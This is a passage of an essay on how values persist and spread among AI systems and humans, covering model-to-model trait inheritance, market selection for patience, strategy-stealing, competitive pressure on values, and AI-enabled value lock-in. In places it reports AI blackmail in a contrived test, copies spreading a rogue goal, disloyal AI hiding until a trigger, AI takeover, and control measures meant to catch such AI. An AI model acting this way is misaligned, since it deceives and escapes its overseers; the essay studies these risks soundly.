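One AI model can inherit traits from another without being a copy of it. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026) studied three "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

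Engels and Nanda report that removing training examples that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to get rid of the trait. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher write the answers eliminated these traits, but dropping the questions did not. The teacher had less influence on negative emotion.

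One of the seven explanations they consider is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's writing even though the writing has nothing to do with the trait. This can happen when both models began from the same initial state. Deleting every mention of the trait would not prevent it. A family of related models could therefore keep a value for many versions without any developer choosing it. Inheritance can also help developers, since Engels and Nanda say that a desirable behaviour becomes easier to pass on to later models once a teacher model has it.

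Values might also spread among copies that are already running, a kind of horizontal transmission. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that if one copy began to pursue an ambitious long-term goal, it might pass the goal to others through shared memory or further learning. The goal might need to arise only once. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of developing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Its spread would then depend on how much the copies shared, which developers can limit by keeping their memories separate.

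### Poor, numerous and adaptive?

Robin Hanson is much more hopeful about selection among digital minds. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he asks whether AI could restore the selection between cultures that he thinks has become too weak. If regulation allowed it, people could make digital minds much faster than the economy grows, so wages would soon fall to subsistence. Digital minds could then succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago, and cultures with bad norms would fail again.

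For a digital mind, subsistence means roughly the cost of the computer it runs on. Suppose this is $1 an hour and competition has pushed pay down to $1.05. A mind that works all the time covers its costs, but one that spends a tenth of its time on art or friendship earns 94.5 cents an hour on average and can't pay for its computer. Selection this strong would correct wasteful norms quickly, but it would also remove much of what people think makes life worthwhile. Power-maximising values, which treat resources and growth as ends in themselves, might prevail.

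A reader of Hanson's post objects that poverty and disease should be easy to prevent in a virtual world. This seems right about disease, because a backup could undo most of the damage, even from a computer virus. It is less convincing about poverty, which Hanson attributes to competition. If companies own the digital minds, they profit from low wages and also decide which minds to keep running. Selection would then favour the traits that owners find useful, which may not be the ones that help a culture of digital minds last.

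Selection between cultures also requires different cultures, and Hanson is unsure whether digital minds would have them. Cheaper travel and communication would push towards a single world culture, but groups might differ in how they handle the transition to digital minds. A large number of minds would not ensure variety, since a billion copies of one model might begin with less of it than a single village.

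Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds made in our image to have less internal drift than people do, and he thinks human control could make things worse. He expects people to restrict digital minds for fear that their goals are misaligned with human ones. Minds living in something like slavery might be unable to form their own cultures, so the whole civilisation, including humans, would keep drifting until the digital minds revolted. Hanson considers this a neglected harm of AI safety efforts.

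Selection would continue even under human control, because owners would keep the minds they liked and switch off the rest. This is domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Hanson's worry about cultural drift could still apply, because owners whose own norms had drifted would choose digital minds that fitted those norms. But giving digital minds control over their own copying could create the feral conditions that Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich all consider dangerous. Hendrycks expects AI to become selfish through much the same competition that Hanson hopes will repair culture.

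Hanson accepts that digital minds would change their values. He thinks people should tolerate about as much change as their own descendants would have made without AI, even if digital minds make it much sooner. This standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how far human values would have moved. People would also have to accept within their lifetimes changes that would otherwise have come long after their deaths.

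## Which values gain wealth and power fastest?

Copying a digital mind may take seconds, but someone has to pay for the computer that runs the copy. How far a value system can spread among digital minds therefore depends on how much its holders own. If AI does nearly all work, most income will come from investments instead of wages. Economists have studied who ends up with the wealth when people differ in how they save and invest, and their best-known result is that patient people do.

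### Patience and accurate forecasts

The market selection hypothesis holds that markets move wealth towards people who make better decisions. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) traces it to a debate about companies. Critics doubted that managers could do the calculations needed to maximise profits, and Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that companies that didn't maximise profits would lose resources anyway. Economists then applied the idea to investors for decades without formally checking it.

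Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied investors who live forever and trade in complete markets, where anyone can buy a claim that pays out in any possible event. They proved that an investor's survival in the market depends on what they believe will happen and how heavily they discount the future, but not on how much they enjoy extra consumption.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a survival index. Let β be a person's discount factor, the weight they give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Let p be the true probability of each possible event and q the probability the person gives it. The index is

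log β − Σ p log(p / q),

where the sum covers all possible events. The sum is zero for someone whose probabilities are exactly right, and it grows as they get worse. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the population eventually vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero. The proof also requires that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and that everyone gives some probability to whatever can actually happen.

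The simplest example uses logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. A person with this utility function consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year and invests the rest. Suppose two groups have the same beliefs but discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. The patient group spends 1% of its wealth a year and the impatient group spends 2%. Both earn the same return on what they invest, so after t years the ratio of the patient group's consumption to the impatient group's has grown by a factor of

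(0.99 / 0.98)ᵗ.

This is 2.8 after a century and 160 after five centuries. The ratio of their wealth grows at the same rate.

| Years | Patient group's share of wealth, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 73% | 3% |
| 200 | 88% | 7% |
| 300 | 95% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 62% |

If both groups start with the same wealth, the impatient group consumes twice as much at first, and the patient group's consumption takes about 68 years to catch up.

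This shift is slow compared with selection through births. Over a 30-year generation, the patient group's wealth grows by a factor of 1.36 relative to the impatient group's. In the two-group model with 85% retention, a small high-fertility group grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to its neighbours in the same time. Higher returns in a booming economy would not speed up the shift in this example, because they would multiply both groups' wealth equally.

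Bad forecasts can cancel out the advantage of patience, so a thrifty group that keeps betting its savings on them can lose its wealth. Suppose people bet every year on an event whose true probability is 50%. Someone who thinks the probability is 57% loses about as much on the survival index as someone whose discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.98. At 60%, the loss is twice as large.

The index doesn't include what people want the money for. Someone who saves to build hospitals does as well as someone who saves to build palaces, if they are equally patient and good at forecasting. But patience depends partly on values. A person who cares as much about people born in 500 years as about people alive today has a reason to invest, while a person who feels bound to relieve suffering now will keep giving money away. Under market selection, the second person's values lose influence even if they are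 morally better.

### When the patient lose

Real markets are incomplete because people can't buy insurance against most of what might happen to them. Blume and Easley show that their result can fail in such markets. In one of their examples, an overly optimistic investor saves too much and comes to dominate the market. Pablo Beker, an economist at the University of Warwick, also finds that incomplete markets can eliminate the more patient investor or the better forecaster, and that sometimes both investors survive.

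Death also weakens market selection for accurate beliefs. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new investors keep replacing old ones, and those with accurate beliefs die before their beliefs can make them rich. The people who move prices are those who were right in the past. Markets would favor accurate beliefs more strongly if people lived much longer, or if AI systems managed fortunes for centuries according to their founders' wishes.

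Rapid growth, which many people expect from AI, could also change the result. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions may fail if total resources grow too quickly. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) find that markets eliminate poor forecasters if either total resources or people's relative risk aversion stays within limits, but that the result does not extend much further. Relative risk aversion, γ, also describes how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), an investor's survival depends on γ as well as patience and accuracy.

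A textbook rule shows why γ matters. If the return on investment is r and a person discounts the future at a rate of δ a year, their consumption grows at a rate of

(r − δ) / γ.

Suppose the return is 10%. A patient group with δ = 1% and γ = 3 increases its consumption by 3% a year. A less patient group with δ = 2% and γ = 1 increases its consumption by 8% a year and eventually owns nearly everything. The patient group expects to be rich later and would get little from being richer still, so it spends more now.

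Most people are probably more like the patient group in this example, because a tenth house adds much less to someone's life than the first. But someone who wants as many happy people as possible, or as many paperclips, never runs out of uses for money. In a fast-growing economy, selection may therefore favour people whose wants have no limit over people who are merely patient.

Wealth also depends on how people learn. Blume and Easley compare people who all update their beliefs correctly on new evidence, and find that those who started with fewer possibilities to rule out do better in the market, as long as one of those possibilities was true. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that investors who only approximate correct updating may do well for a while and still lose everything in the long run. If AI systems forecast much better than people, a community that refused to use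 them could retain nearly all its children as members and still lose most of its share of the world's wealth.

### Wealth after full automation

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to remove the main obstacle to endless accumulation. When the rich accumulated capital in the past, each additional machine earned less because workers had less use for it, just as a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. Workers also became more valuable because there were more machines for them to use. Robots that can do any job don't need workers, so their owners can keep adding more without returns falling in this way.

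Trammell and Patel think that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to people who were rich at the transition, or to their heirs. Within that group, it would go to those who saved the most and invested for the long run. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control "all the galaxies".

Most people would have very little wealth to invest, however patient they were. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Selection for patience would therefore start among a small group of rich people, and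 the values found in that group would depend partly on who happened to buy the right shares.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* objects that capital can crowd out wages through accumulation alone only if its return always exceeds depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting. If the return fell below that, even patient people would stop accumulating. The objection is serious because a resource that robots can't make, such as land or energy, might become the new bottleneck and lower the return.

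*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a different argument, that each person's share of wealth will stay about the same because everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return. This would also require people to save at equal rates. With a return of 10%, the wealth of a group that reinvests nine-tenths of its income grows by 9% a year, while the wealth of a group that reinvests half grows by 5%. Over a century, the first group's wealth grows 42-fold relative to the second's. Trammell and Patel also doubt that returns would be equal, because the fastest-growing companies often accept money only from large private investors.

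### Can anyone copy the winning strategy?

Patience can be a strategy as well as a value. A group that loves festivals could invest for 500 years and then hold far grander ones. If every group can invest this way, those that love festivals will fare no worse than those that value wealth for its own sake.

Paul Christiano generalised this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose AI systems that don't share human goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The assumption is that, whatever these AIs do to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally large group of people can do something similar and gain about as much. The people's influence must also be flexible, meaning they can decide later what to do with it.

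Christiano draws on an argument by Jessica Taylor. If an AI starts with 1% of influence, the people who hold the other 99% can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much influence as the AI. If each group is also as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, so together they would keep 99%. More generally, if anyone could copy any strategy, whatever their values, competition would leave each value system with the share of power it started with.

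The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. An AI system working for a charity can make the same trades as one working for a miser, with the profits going to the charity instead. The assumption is less plausible for strategies that work better for larger groups. If a majority does business mainly with people who share its values, a minority can copy the strategy but won't benefit as much, because it has fewer people to trade with.

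Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to be useful. He considers AI alignment the most important of these. If people can build powerful AI but can't make it pursue their goals, they can't copy a strategy that depends on aligned AI. The clearest failure in history is the change of values between generations. A 16th-century noble with specific wishes for the distant future had no reliable way to make later generations carry them out. Christiano worries less about this, partly because he is inclined to let later generations follow their own values, as earlier generations did for his.

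Another failure resembles market selection. In Christiano's example, the AI spends all its resources on influencing the future and people spend only a tenth of theirs, so the AI might get about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if people put their tenth into a fund and leave it alone. But if they withdraw a little every year, the gap keeps growing, as it did between the two groups with different discount factors.

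Threats are harder to copy. If a group with 1% of the power doesn't mind the world being destroyed, it can demand half of everything in return for not destroying it. The other 99% can't credibly make the same threat.

*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show how this could happen even when both sides have the same weapon. Player A values its own win at 3 and B's win at 2. Player B values its own win at 3 and A's win at 0. If both lose, both get 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

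B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 that B expects from passing. A can work this out, so A expects 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, and 2 from surrendering, and therefore surrenders. B wins every time because B's victory is still worth 2 to A, while A's victory is worth nothing to B. Taylor's symmetry argument doesn't apply here because it assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. When everyone can lose together, tolerant values may be at a disadvantage.

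### Will competition stop shaping values?

If strategy-stealing worked perfectly, so that agents with any values could copy the most successful strategies, competition would select for effective methods but not for particular values. The usual argument for expecting this is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice when acting on its tastes was reducing its power. For example, an AI system that loved leisure would see its hard-working rivals pulling ahead, work as hard as they did, and enjoy its leisure after the contest was over.

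The plan works only if the system still values leisure by then. In a long contest, it would redesign itself or hand over to successors many times, and each time it would have to check that the new version shared its values. A rival willing to hand power to any successor could skip these checks.

Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources, and each new version doubles what the previous one had. The careful system takes 11 months to build and check a version, and the reckless one takes 10 months. After ten years, the reckless system's successors have about 2.1 times as much as the careful system's. But suppose the careful system's successors all keep its values, while 10% of the reckless system's successors adopt other values at each handover. Then 28% of the reckless system's successors still hold the original values after ten years, and they have about 0.6 times as much as the careful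 system's successors. If 5% change at each handover, 54% still hold the original values, and they have about 1.15 times as much.

Competition can therefore favour some checking without favouring the most checking possible. The reckless system also produces new values at every handover, so selection acts on a wider variety of values. If AI made checking take almost no time or effort, perhaps because AI systems could inspect one another's minds, the careful system would lose little by checking and decoupling would become more likely. Near-perfect copying isn't enough, because a successor with a better design is no longer a copy.

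Human history offers only weak evidence. Some colonies that broke away from their parent country still spread much of its language and law. The societies that police their members' beliefs most strictly are not the most powerful today, which suggests that preserving values makes it harder to gain power. That difficulty may not apply to AI systems, which might be able to inspect their successors' minds in a way that people can't inspect their children's.

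### Races and built-in disadvantages

The worry that competition could destroy what people care about is older than modern AI. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Robin Hanson modelled a race to colonise space in which the frontier fills with the descendants of those who moved on fastest, so selection determines how colonists there behave. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom warned that minds designed only for useful work could outcompete minds that enjoy anything, until perhaps nobody conscious was left.

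In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith thinks human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive. Human values could still compete if AI systems earned money and fought wars on people's behalf. But even AI that served people perfectly might lose because of what those people had asked it to do.

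Carlsmith separates such built-in disadvantages from races that hurt everyone in them. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to own fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, and rival colonists who burn resources to travel faster would all prefer to slow down. An agreement that everyone trusted would leave every side better off, and he hopes better technology will make such agreements easier.

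Agreements help much less when one side's values make it weaker. Carlsmith gives several examples of how good values could put their holders at a disadvantage:

- They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, or to use a strategy that involves suffering or tyranny.
- They may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies.
- They may spend resources on preventing value drift while a rival doesn't care what its successors want.
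- Other values may be easier to persuade people of.
- They may stop to think while a rival rushes ahead, even if the rival would regret it after thinking.
- A rival may hold power-maximising values.

Some of these disadvantages could work in the other direction. Christiano points out that an AI could threaten people with an engineered plague, but that AI also depends on complicated infrastructure that may be just as easy to attack. A rival that cheats can also lose its allies. People sometimes cite the success of liberal democracies as evidence that decent values help a society gain power, but Carlsmith thinks a century of data is too little to rule out that a harsher system would do better.

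### Burning a galaxy for speed

Of his examples, Carlsmith worries most about power-maximising values. If a fleet's owners want to fill a new galaxy with happy people, or even with paperclips, they will want to keep most of it. A power-maximising rival might burn the whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster. If the next galaxy were ten million light years away and the first fleet travelled at 90% of the speed of light, the rival would arrive about 110,000 years earlier.

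The paperclip maker would sign a treaty against burning galaxies because it wants to use them, but the power-maximiser has no reason to sign because it only wants to grow as fast as possible. Everyone else has to fall behind, burn galaxies too and lose the resources they were competing for, or stop the power-maximiser by force.

Carlsmith admits that he chose this opponent to make the point. It would be very surprising if strategy-stealing held against every imaginable value system, and the actual contest may never produce an opponent like this one. But he also sees pressure towards such values, because anyone who starts to value money or territory for its own sake may gain a small advantage over people who still want it for something else. Values could therefore become more power-maximising in small steps. Carlsmith first called such values "locust-like", but said during the talk that he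 regretted comparing beings who hold them to pests.

The loss from leaving power-maximisers alone also depends on whether conquest is worthwhile. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that space is mostly defence-dominant, meaning that whoever reaches a galaxy first can easily hold it against latecomers. The expected loss would then be about 20% of the future's value. Every fleet might also get close to the speed of light, in which case burning a galaxy for extra speed would gain almost nothing.

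The 20% figure seems optimistic even if the commenter is right that defence takes few resources. A group could protect the galaxies it already holds, but a faster rival could still reach most of the others first. A race to launch probes would also favour people who hadn't stopped to think about what they wanted. Commenters also raise the possibility that a group with few resources might destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state.

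### Could competition produce good values?

Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 keynote that people who fear competition overlook what it has already produced. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, in an ocean with few different habitats, yet they have not converged on one perfect species. Frequency-dependent selection prevents this, because a type does worse as it becomes more common and other types evolve to exploit or resist it.

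The replicator equation shows how this preserves variety. A type that always grows faster than its rivals takes over. But suppose its advantage in growth rate, f₁ − f₂, shrinks as its share x of the population rises, so that

f₁ − f₂ = 0.1 − 0.2x.

The type then gains share until it makes up half the population, and loses share above that. Millidge compares this to politics, where smaller powers band together against whichever one is about to dominate. Such alliances would also check power-maximisers, if the others noticed in time.

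Millidge makes a similar case for kindness. Humans evolved under harsh competition, and groups whose members helped one another beat less cooperative groups. In his view, moral ideas such as honour, charity and liberal tolerance spread because they keep large groups cooperating. AI systems that competed with one another might therefore develop similar ideas. He also thinks that relaxing competition mostly lets values drift towards things nobody wants, which is close to Hanson's view of modern culture.

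His argument depends on conditions that he admits AI might not meet. People have good reason to keep promises to others of roughly equal power, especially when they might be punished for breaking them. But one AI system might become stronger than all the others combined. A system might also be able to calculate exactly when betrayal was safe, and so not need a general habit of honesty. AI systems might also merge instead of cooperating as separate agents.

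Even if AI systems cooperated, they might leave people out. Humans evolved to be kind to one another but still keep billions of animals in factory farms, because animals have nothing to bargain with. Companies also have reputations and keep agreements, but few people would be content with a future that contained only companies. Millidge gives good reasons to expect a competitive world to be varied and full of cooperation, but it is much less clear whether anyone in it would care about the weak.

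### How bad would a power-maximising world be?

Carlsmith is not sure that a civilisation of power-maximisers would lack conscious beings. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, so they would need to be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their civilisation would be full of conscious beings, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to say whether that is true.

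Carlsmith is less hopeful about other good things. Pleasure might come with getting what one wants, but the connection seems looser. Some people think beauty follows from function, as in a gazelle, but he doesn't find missiles especially beautiful. Friendship might survive among beings that were useful to one another, while concern for the weak would probably disappear. If competition rewards only one of two different things, he expects that they will eventually stop occurring together.

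Constant competition might at least keep such a world from being monotonous, since rivals would keep developing new strategies, as species do in an ecosystem. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about it as they do about nature, which some find wonderful and others find full of suffering. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, so people shouldn't simply let it happen, though he is also frightened by the control needed to prevent it.

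## Can AI fix values in place permanently?

A power strong enough to stop unlimited competition might also be able to fix one set of values in place permanently. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

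Lock-in here means a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out in the long run. In global value lock-in, that feature is which values powerful actors hold, and those actors must be very unlikely to adopt other values afterwards. It need not last forever, but it must last for millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

This definition does not depend on whether anyone could change course. It covers a dictator who could step down but never will. It also covers a society that has thought about its values for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, although most people would find that much less worrying.

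Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible, but say little about how likely people are to build one. Much of their argument also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power.

### Storing values without loss

People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask its authors about technologies invented since. An AI system could spend years learning what an institution's founders meant, including how they would want their principles to apply in unusual cases, and then answer questions about those principles indefinitely. If software emulations of human brains become possible, the founders could store their own minds.

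Computer files can decay too, but this is the easiest problem to solve. An institution can keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly, and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has an independent chance p of flipping between checks. The chance that most of n copies flip, so that the wrong value wins, is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

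where the sum covers every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. The table assumes terrible storage, in which 1% of bits flip every year, and a file of a trillion bits that the institution checks once a year.

| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit in one year | Wrong bits after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about half the file |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | about half the file |
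| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | about 440 million |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | about 32 |
| 31 | 1 in 380 sextillion | almost certainly none |

Every two extra copies reduce the risk by a factor of about 26. Real storage is far more reliable than this, and engineers have much more efficient methods than keeping whole copies.

The calculation fails if one event damages many copies at once, so the copies have to be far apart. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of a natural disaster causing human extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 this century. Over a million years at that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 63%, so a very long-lived institution would probably have to survive something that people could not. They think AI could do so, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and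 computers can run on nuclear power.

### AI that stays loyal

Even a perfect record of someone's values has no effect unless people or AI systems act on it. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and their successors reinterpret what they inherit. AI systems could replace them if designers can give the systems the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to be easier for an institution that already dominates the world than for companies in a race. Such an institution would need only human-level AI, could spend years studying each system, and could ban more capable but less loyal systems. The researchers also expect that if people deploy powerful AI without solving this problem, misaligned AI will end up in charge, which could lock in values that no human chose.

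A system that starts out loyal might still change as it learns about the world. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI system's values are like this too, new experience could shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know.
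- It does this with many copies, gives each the evidence in a different order, and lets them discuss the question or vote.
- It resets systems that do routine work to a tested state as often as possible.
- Where a task needs long experience, such as research, copies with less experience supervise the work and must approve each new idea.

William MacAskill compares the first check to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

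Majority votes among copies of an AI protect its values only against random drift. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others. A vote among 11 copies then goes wrong about six times in a million. But copies of the same mind are especially likely to make the same mistake. If one case in a hundred involves an argument that misleads every copy in the same way, the vote goes wrong at least 1% of the time, however many copies take part.

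An institution could avoid whatever turns loyal AI systems against its founding principles. If a particular argument reliably did this, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else. It could even forbid research in philosophy, or stop all technological progress so that new dilemmas never arose. These measures make lock-in more plausible but less attractive, since the most stable institutions might be those that suppress inquiry.

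Tests could also miss a disloyal system, which might behave well until it sees a signal that its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising systems whenever something unprecedented happens and reading their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that AI designed for this purpose could be transparent enough. They are less certain about giving AI the right values and preserving them than about any other step in their argument.

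### Keeping rivals down

Governments usually fall because soldiers and officials stop obeying, or because stronger outsiders defeat them. If AI systems ran the army, the police and the power stations, a strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten the government. Its opponents would have to do active harm, which the government could watch for.

Using AI to monitor every person could be affordable. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, $10 an hour rented about as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. Running an AI system on that much computing power around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year for each person monitored. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, it would cost less than $900 a year. At the rates of decline they report for past decades, a fall that large would take between 8 and 26 years.

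That much surveillance may be unnecessary. An institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for space without permission. It could even let people change its policies by voting, while remaining stable against every other source of change.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Alien civilisations are the main threat such a society couldn't plan for, but models suggest that people won't meet any for billions of years.

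### Why values have changed so far

No government has kept its values unchanged for even a thousand years, but this is weak evidence against permanent value lock-in if AI removes the causes of past change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds several ways this could happen. The table combines his list with the earlier one by Finnveden and colleagues.

| Past cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
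|---|---|---|
| Leaders and generations die | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | People who don't age, and AI systems that never have to |
| Children differ from their parents | Younger scientists accept theories that older ones reject | Designing the next generation's values |
| People change their minds | Believers lose their faith | Editing one's own mind so that a belief can't change |
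| Other states invade or set an example | The "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | World government, or defence-dominance |
| New technology favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Running out of major inventions |
| Supporters rebel | Soldiers join a coup | AI armies and police |

Stopping rulers from ageing might do less to fix values in place than it seems. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist countries. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years, evidently because most lose power in other ways first. Not ageing would therefore help a ruler much more if AI also prevented coups and invasions.

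Most minds may soon be AI systems, and whoever makes them will choose their preferences. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without a strong push towards existing beliefs. If every parent and company designed minds that agreed with current morality, that source of change would disappear, even in a free society where no one had seized power. In the two-group model, retention would then be close to 100%.

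Editing one's own mind could have a similar effect. A religious extremist might make themselves so certain of their faith that no evidence could change their mind. Moderate people might face social pressure to make some views unthinkable to themselves. A preference can also be self-preserving. For example, someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to go on wanting to obey, has no reason to undo the change later.

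If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

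### From ten years to a million

A government could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years, but use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this is possible, the decisive moment could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risks fall. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods cover more than a million years. A government with a 10% chance of losing power in each period has a 17% chance of surviving all 17, and if the risk never falls, it will eventually lose power. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, its chance of surviving indefinitely is 81%. Past governments also had decades to entrench themselves, and they still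 fell. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if AI makes each period substantially safer than the last.

Rulers would have reasons to try to fix values in place. Some might want to protect an ideology. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Leaders without an ideology might also want stability to stay alive. If AI packed decades of wars and inventions into a few years, people who hoped to keep their power for a normal lifetime would need unusually stable institutions, which they could then make last longer with little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues add that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, society will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63%.

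MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future will be either good (scored 1) or bad (scored 0), and both are equally likely, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If events this century make one outcome 79% likely and the other 21%, the variance falls by a third, to about 0.17. On this estimate, people alive now could affect the distant future a great deal, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

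### Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias post responding to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson denies that immortality brings stability. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing it, and it tends to stop working well as it ages. Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part of the mind that learning can't affect.

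The comparison with firms is weak, because members of a firm come and go and bring their own values with them. Software is a better comparison. A stored program doesn't wear out, but the systems around it change, and people have to alter the program to keep up. An AI institution would face the same problem if it wanted to keep growing and inventing. It could avoid the problem by stopping progress everywhere, but only if it already controlled the world. Otherwise, it would have to either adapt, in which case its values could change, or fall behind.

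Hanson's second objection is that stable values don't bring power. Immortals could still compete with one another, and until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria, which compete constantly, were immortal. He thinks a takeover would require one AI system to quickly get far ahead of everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

MacAskill's later essay relies on a broader version of this scenario, an intelligence explosion in which AI speeds up its own development and turns a country's small lead into a decisive one. This depends on the kind of growth. If two countries' capabilities both double every year, a 10% lead stays a 10% lead. But suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its capability x, so that

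dx/dt = x².

If one country starts at 1 and the other at 0.9, the first reaches 100 when the second is at about 8. Growth this fast can't continue for long, and the slower country might steal the technology or attack before the gap became too wide. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. If that estimate is right, Hanson's objection is much less persuasive, though a single winner would still not be certain.

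Hanson also warns that trying to prevent lock-in could cause it. *What We Owe the Future* favours institutions strong enough to limit competition while people work out what is right, and he thinks such institutions would themselves be well placed to lock in values.

### Do AI agents keep their goals?

Researchers have measured whether AI agents keep a goal throughout a long task, though nobody can test an AI system for a million years. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, then sent it news and emails that favoured the other goal. Their drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of money invested in line with the original goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

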